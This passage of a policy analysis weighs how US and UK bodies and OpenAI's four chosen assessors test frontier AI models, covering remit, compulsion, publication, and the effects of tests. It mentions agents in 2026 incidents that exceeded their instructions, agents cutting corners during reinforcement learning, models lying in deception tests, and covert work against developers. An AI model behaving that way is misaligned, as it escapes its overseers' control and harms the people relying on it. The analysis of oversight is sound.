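The request also put UK AISI's deception tests at risk. No American agency is known to run such tests, so a delay would probably have weakened checks on deception by AI models for American users too.

The policy lasted only a few weeks. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed it, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic didn't immediately respond to Reuters, so the report lacked official confirmation. But UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra the following month, before OpenAI released it, which suggests the institute regained access to OpenAI's models. It's less clear how soon Anthropic resumed sharing its unreleased models.

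### A narrow remit or a broad one?

With $10 million a year, CAISI could argue for testing only hacking and doing it well. Hacking tests have clear results, and American agencies know a great deal about real attackers. A shallow biology or deception test might be worse than none if a company could cite it as evidence that its model is safe. Testing for each new hazard also takes staff away from keeping the existing tests hard enough, and even a very difficult test can quickly become too easy, as Zero Energy shows.

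The case for a broad remit is that a model could pass a strict hacking test and still give dangerous help with a pathogen. Many of the worst incidents of 2026 involved agents that went beyond their instructions, which a test of hacking skill alone would not have predicted. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, went further, telling Associated Press that treating model safety as a national security matter overshadows the risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

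Advocates of broader testing have the better argument about which hazards somebody should test for, but that doesn't mean one small center should test for them all. CAISI could cover more hazards by borrowing more experts from other agencies, provided it clearly reported how thoroughly it had tested for each.

### Voluntary or compulsory?

All five major American developers already voluntarily let CAISI test their models, and companies that want to cooperate often give testers more than a law could easily specify. For example, OpenAI gave UK AISI unreleased prototypes of its safeguards and worked with it on repairs for months. A company required by law to submit to testing might hand over only what the statute required. Compulsory testing could also delay every launch if the agency running it had too few staff.

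When testing is voluntary, a government tester cannot compel a developer that refuses access, offers only a few days, or withholds the version of its model with refusals removed. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November to close this gap. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) their most powerful models before first release and after any substantial modification, along with information about training, safety tests and launch plans.

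Under the bill, the NSA would have 30 days, with a possible 30 more, to look for abilities that could enable serious cyber attacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The bill sensibly includes modified models, since two versions of a model can perform quite differently. But the reviews, as described, don't cover deception or agents that break limits on their own.

Senator Maggie Hassan has promised an early hearing in the new Congress on AI risks to homeland security and critical infrastructure, according to MeriTalk. A hearing can make company executives and officials answer questions in public, but it can't require anyone to submit a model for testing.

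Democrats will have a 56-44 majority in the Senate and at least 259 seats in the House, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That should let them investigate whatever they like, but they will need Republican help to pass most laws, because a Senate minority can usually block a bill with fewer than 60 votes and Trump could veto anything that passes. A mandatory test would therefore need support from both parties. The Gottheimer-Lawler bill has that support at least among its sponsors.

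### Secret or published results?

Officials have good reasons to keep some test results secret. A detailed report on how a model got into a network could serve as instructions for attackers, and a developer may be more open with testers who won't publish its model's weaknesses.

But testers can publish a result without the method. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) names the models, describes the type of network, and states that the testers had switched off the hacking safeguards, so the results don't apply to the public versions. The institute also disclosed its own set-up error. These details let readers judge how far to rely on the findings. Nobody outside the American framework can do the same for its reviews.

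Publishing test results also helps people defend themselves. After the Zero Energy results came out, the National Cyber Security Centre advised British organisations to treat any analysis of their cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, and to take old systems offline. A confidential report to OpenAI could not have prompted those organisations to act. The stronger case is for keeping the test questions secret and publishing the findings, with a delay where a flaw still needs fixing.

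### Government testers or private assessors?

In November 2026 OpenAI named four outside groups that would assess its models and safety measures from inside the company. IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

| Assessor | Task |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it |
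| METR | Two assessments, of alignment and of monitoring, centred on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own tests of how models behave after training |
| Goodfire | Analysis of models during training, to find faults and improve alignment |

Agents may learn to cut corners during reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. Depending on the task, the assessors can see source code, training data, monitoring systems and versions of a model saved at different points in training, and can talk to the researchers who built them. Apollo will also get records of behaviour that OpenAI flagged and of how the company responded. This is close to the access required in the last row of the first table, and more than any government is known to have received.

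Private groups can probably hire specialists faster than a government department and work on a model throughout its development. In tests for deception and for agents that break limits, those advantages may matter more than official status. OpenAI also says the results will become public, although Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers.

However, OpenAI chose these assessors, and companies can limit what such groups see or stop using them. An assessor that wants to be invited back may hesitate to publish a damaging conclusion. OpenAI also had reasons to look cooperative, because it was under pressure over its agents' break-ins and the White House Accord committed it to independent assessments. Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews.

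Logan Koepke of the technology nonprofit Upturn asked what role government testing has left if companies arrange their own outside evaluators. One answer is to divide the work by hazard, because governments have secret knowledge about weapons and attackers that private groups can't get, while the four assessors have deeper access for studying deception. The public would still rely on assessors chosen by the company for the hazards that are hardest to test. A government could reduce this dependence by setting the minimum access an assessor must have, requiring publication, and repeating some of the tests itself.

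### What has followed from test results

The clearest effects so far are repairs to safeguards and products. The first three cases below come mainly from the companies' own accounts.

| Test | What followed | Did the test cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI's test of ChatGPT Agent, 2025 | OpenAI fixed the flaw within one business day | Yes |
| CAISI and UK AISI's tests of Anthropic's biological filters | Anthropic redesigned part of its safeguards | Yes |
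| UK AISI's tests of OpenAI's biological safeguards, May to August 2025 | OpenAI changed the product and retrained its filters | Yes |
| UK AISI's test of GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | OpenAI released the model with stricter protections against risky hacking requests, and required extra vetting for wider access | Not established |

OpenAI told reporters that UK AISI had tested an earlier version of GPT-6.2 and that the released model had stronger safeguards, according to TRT Haber. Those safeguards were not necessarily a response to the tests. UK AISI had asked for the safeguards to be off, and OpenAI had already restricted the hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra in September, so it may well have planned the same protections for GPT-6.2 before the tests began.

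There appears to be no public case of a government test delaying a release. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own tests. Earlier in 2026, the US government blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to foreign nationals, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by Stan, but the report doesn't link that restriction to a test result. A confidential government test may have led a company to postpone a launch without saying so.

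Test results can also influence ministers. The day before UK AISI's findings on Zero Energy were published, the prime minister, who had already received them, said it was time to draw a clear line to keep people in control of AI. This is evidence that the findings got attention at the top of government, but he didn't say what a developer would have to do if its model crossed the line.

No American or British body has published a rule for what happens when a model fails. UK AISI leaves release decisions to developers, and the criteria of the American framework are secret. It also isn't obvious what counts as failing. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in every run, which shows an alarming level of ability, but releasing it could still be reasonable if its safeguards were strong enough. A workable rule would have to tie safeguards to ability, for example by requiring a certain level of protection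 once a model passed a certain level of skill. For deception, nobody has agreed how often a model would have to lie across runs to fail.

The Gottheimer-Lawler bill comes closest to a rule with consequences, because a developer could generally deploy its model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations. But if the agency missed its deadline, the developer could deploy the model anyway. This would protect companies from endless delay, but an understaffed agency would let models through untested.
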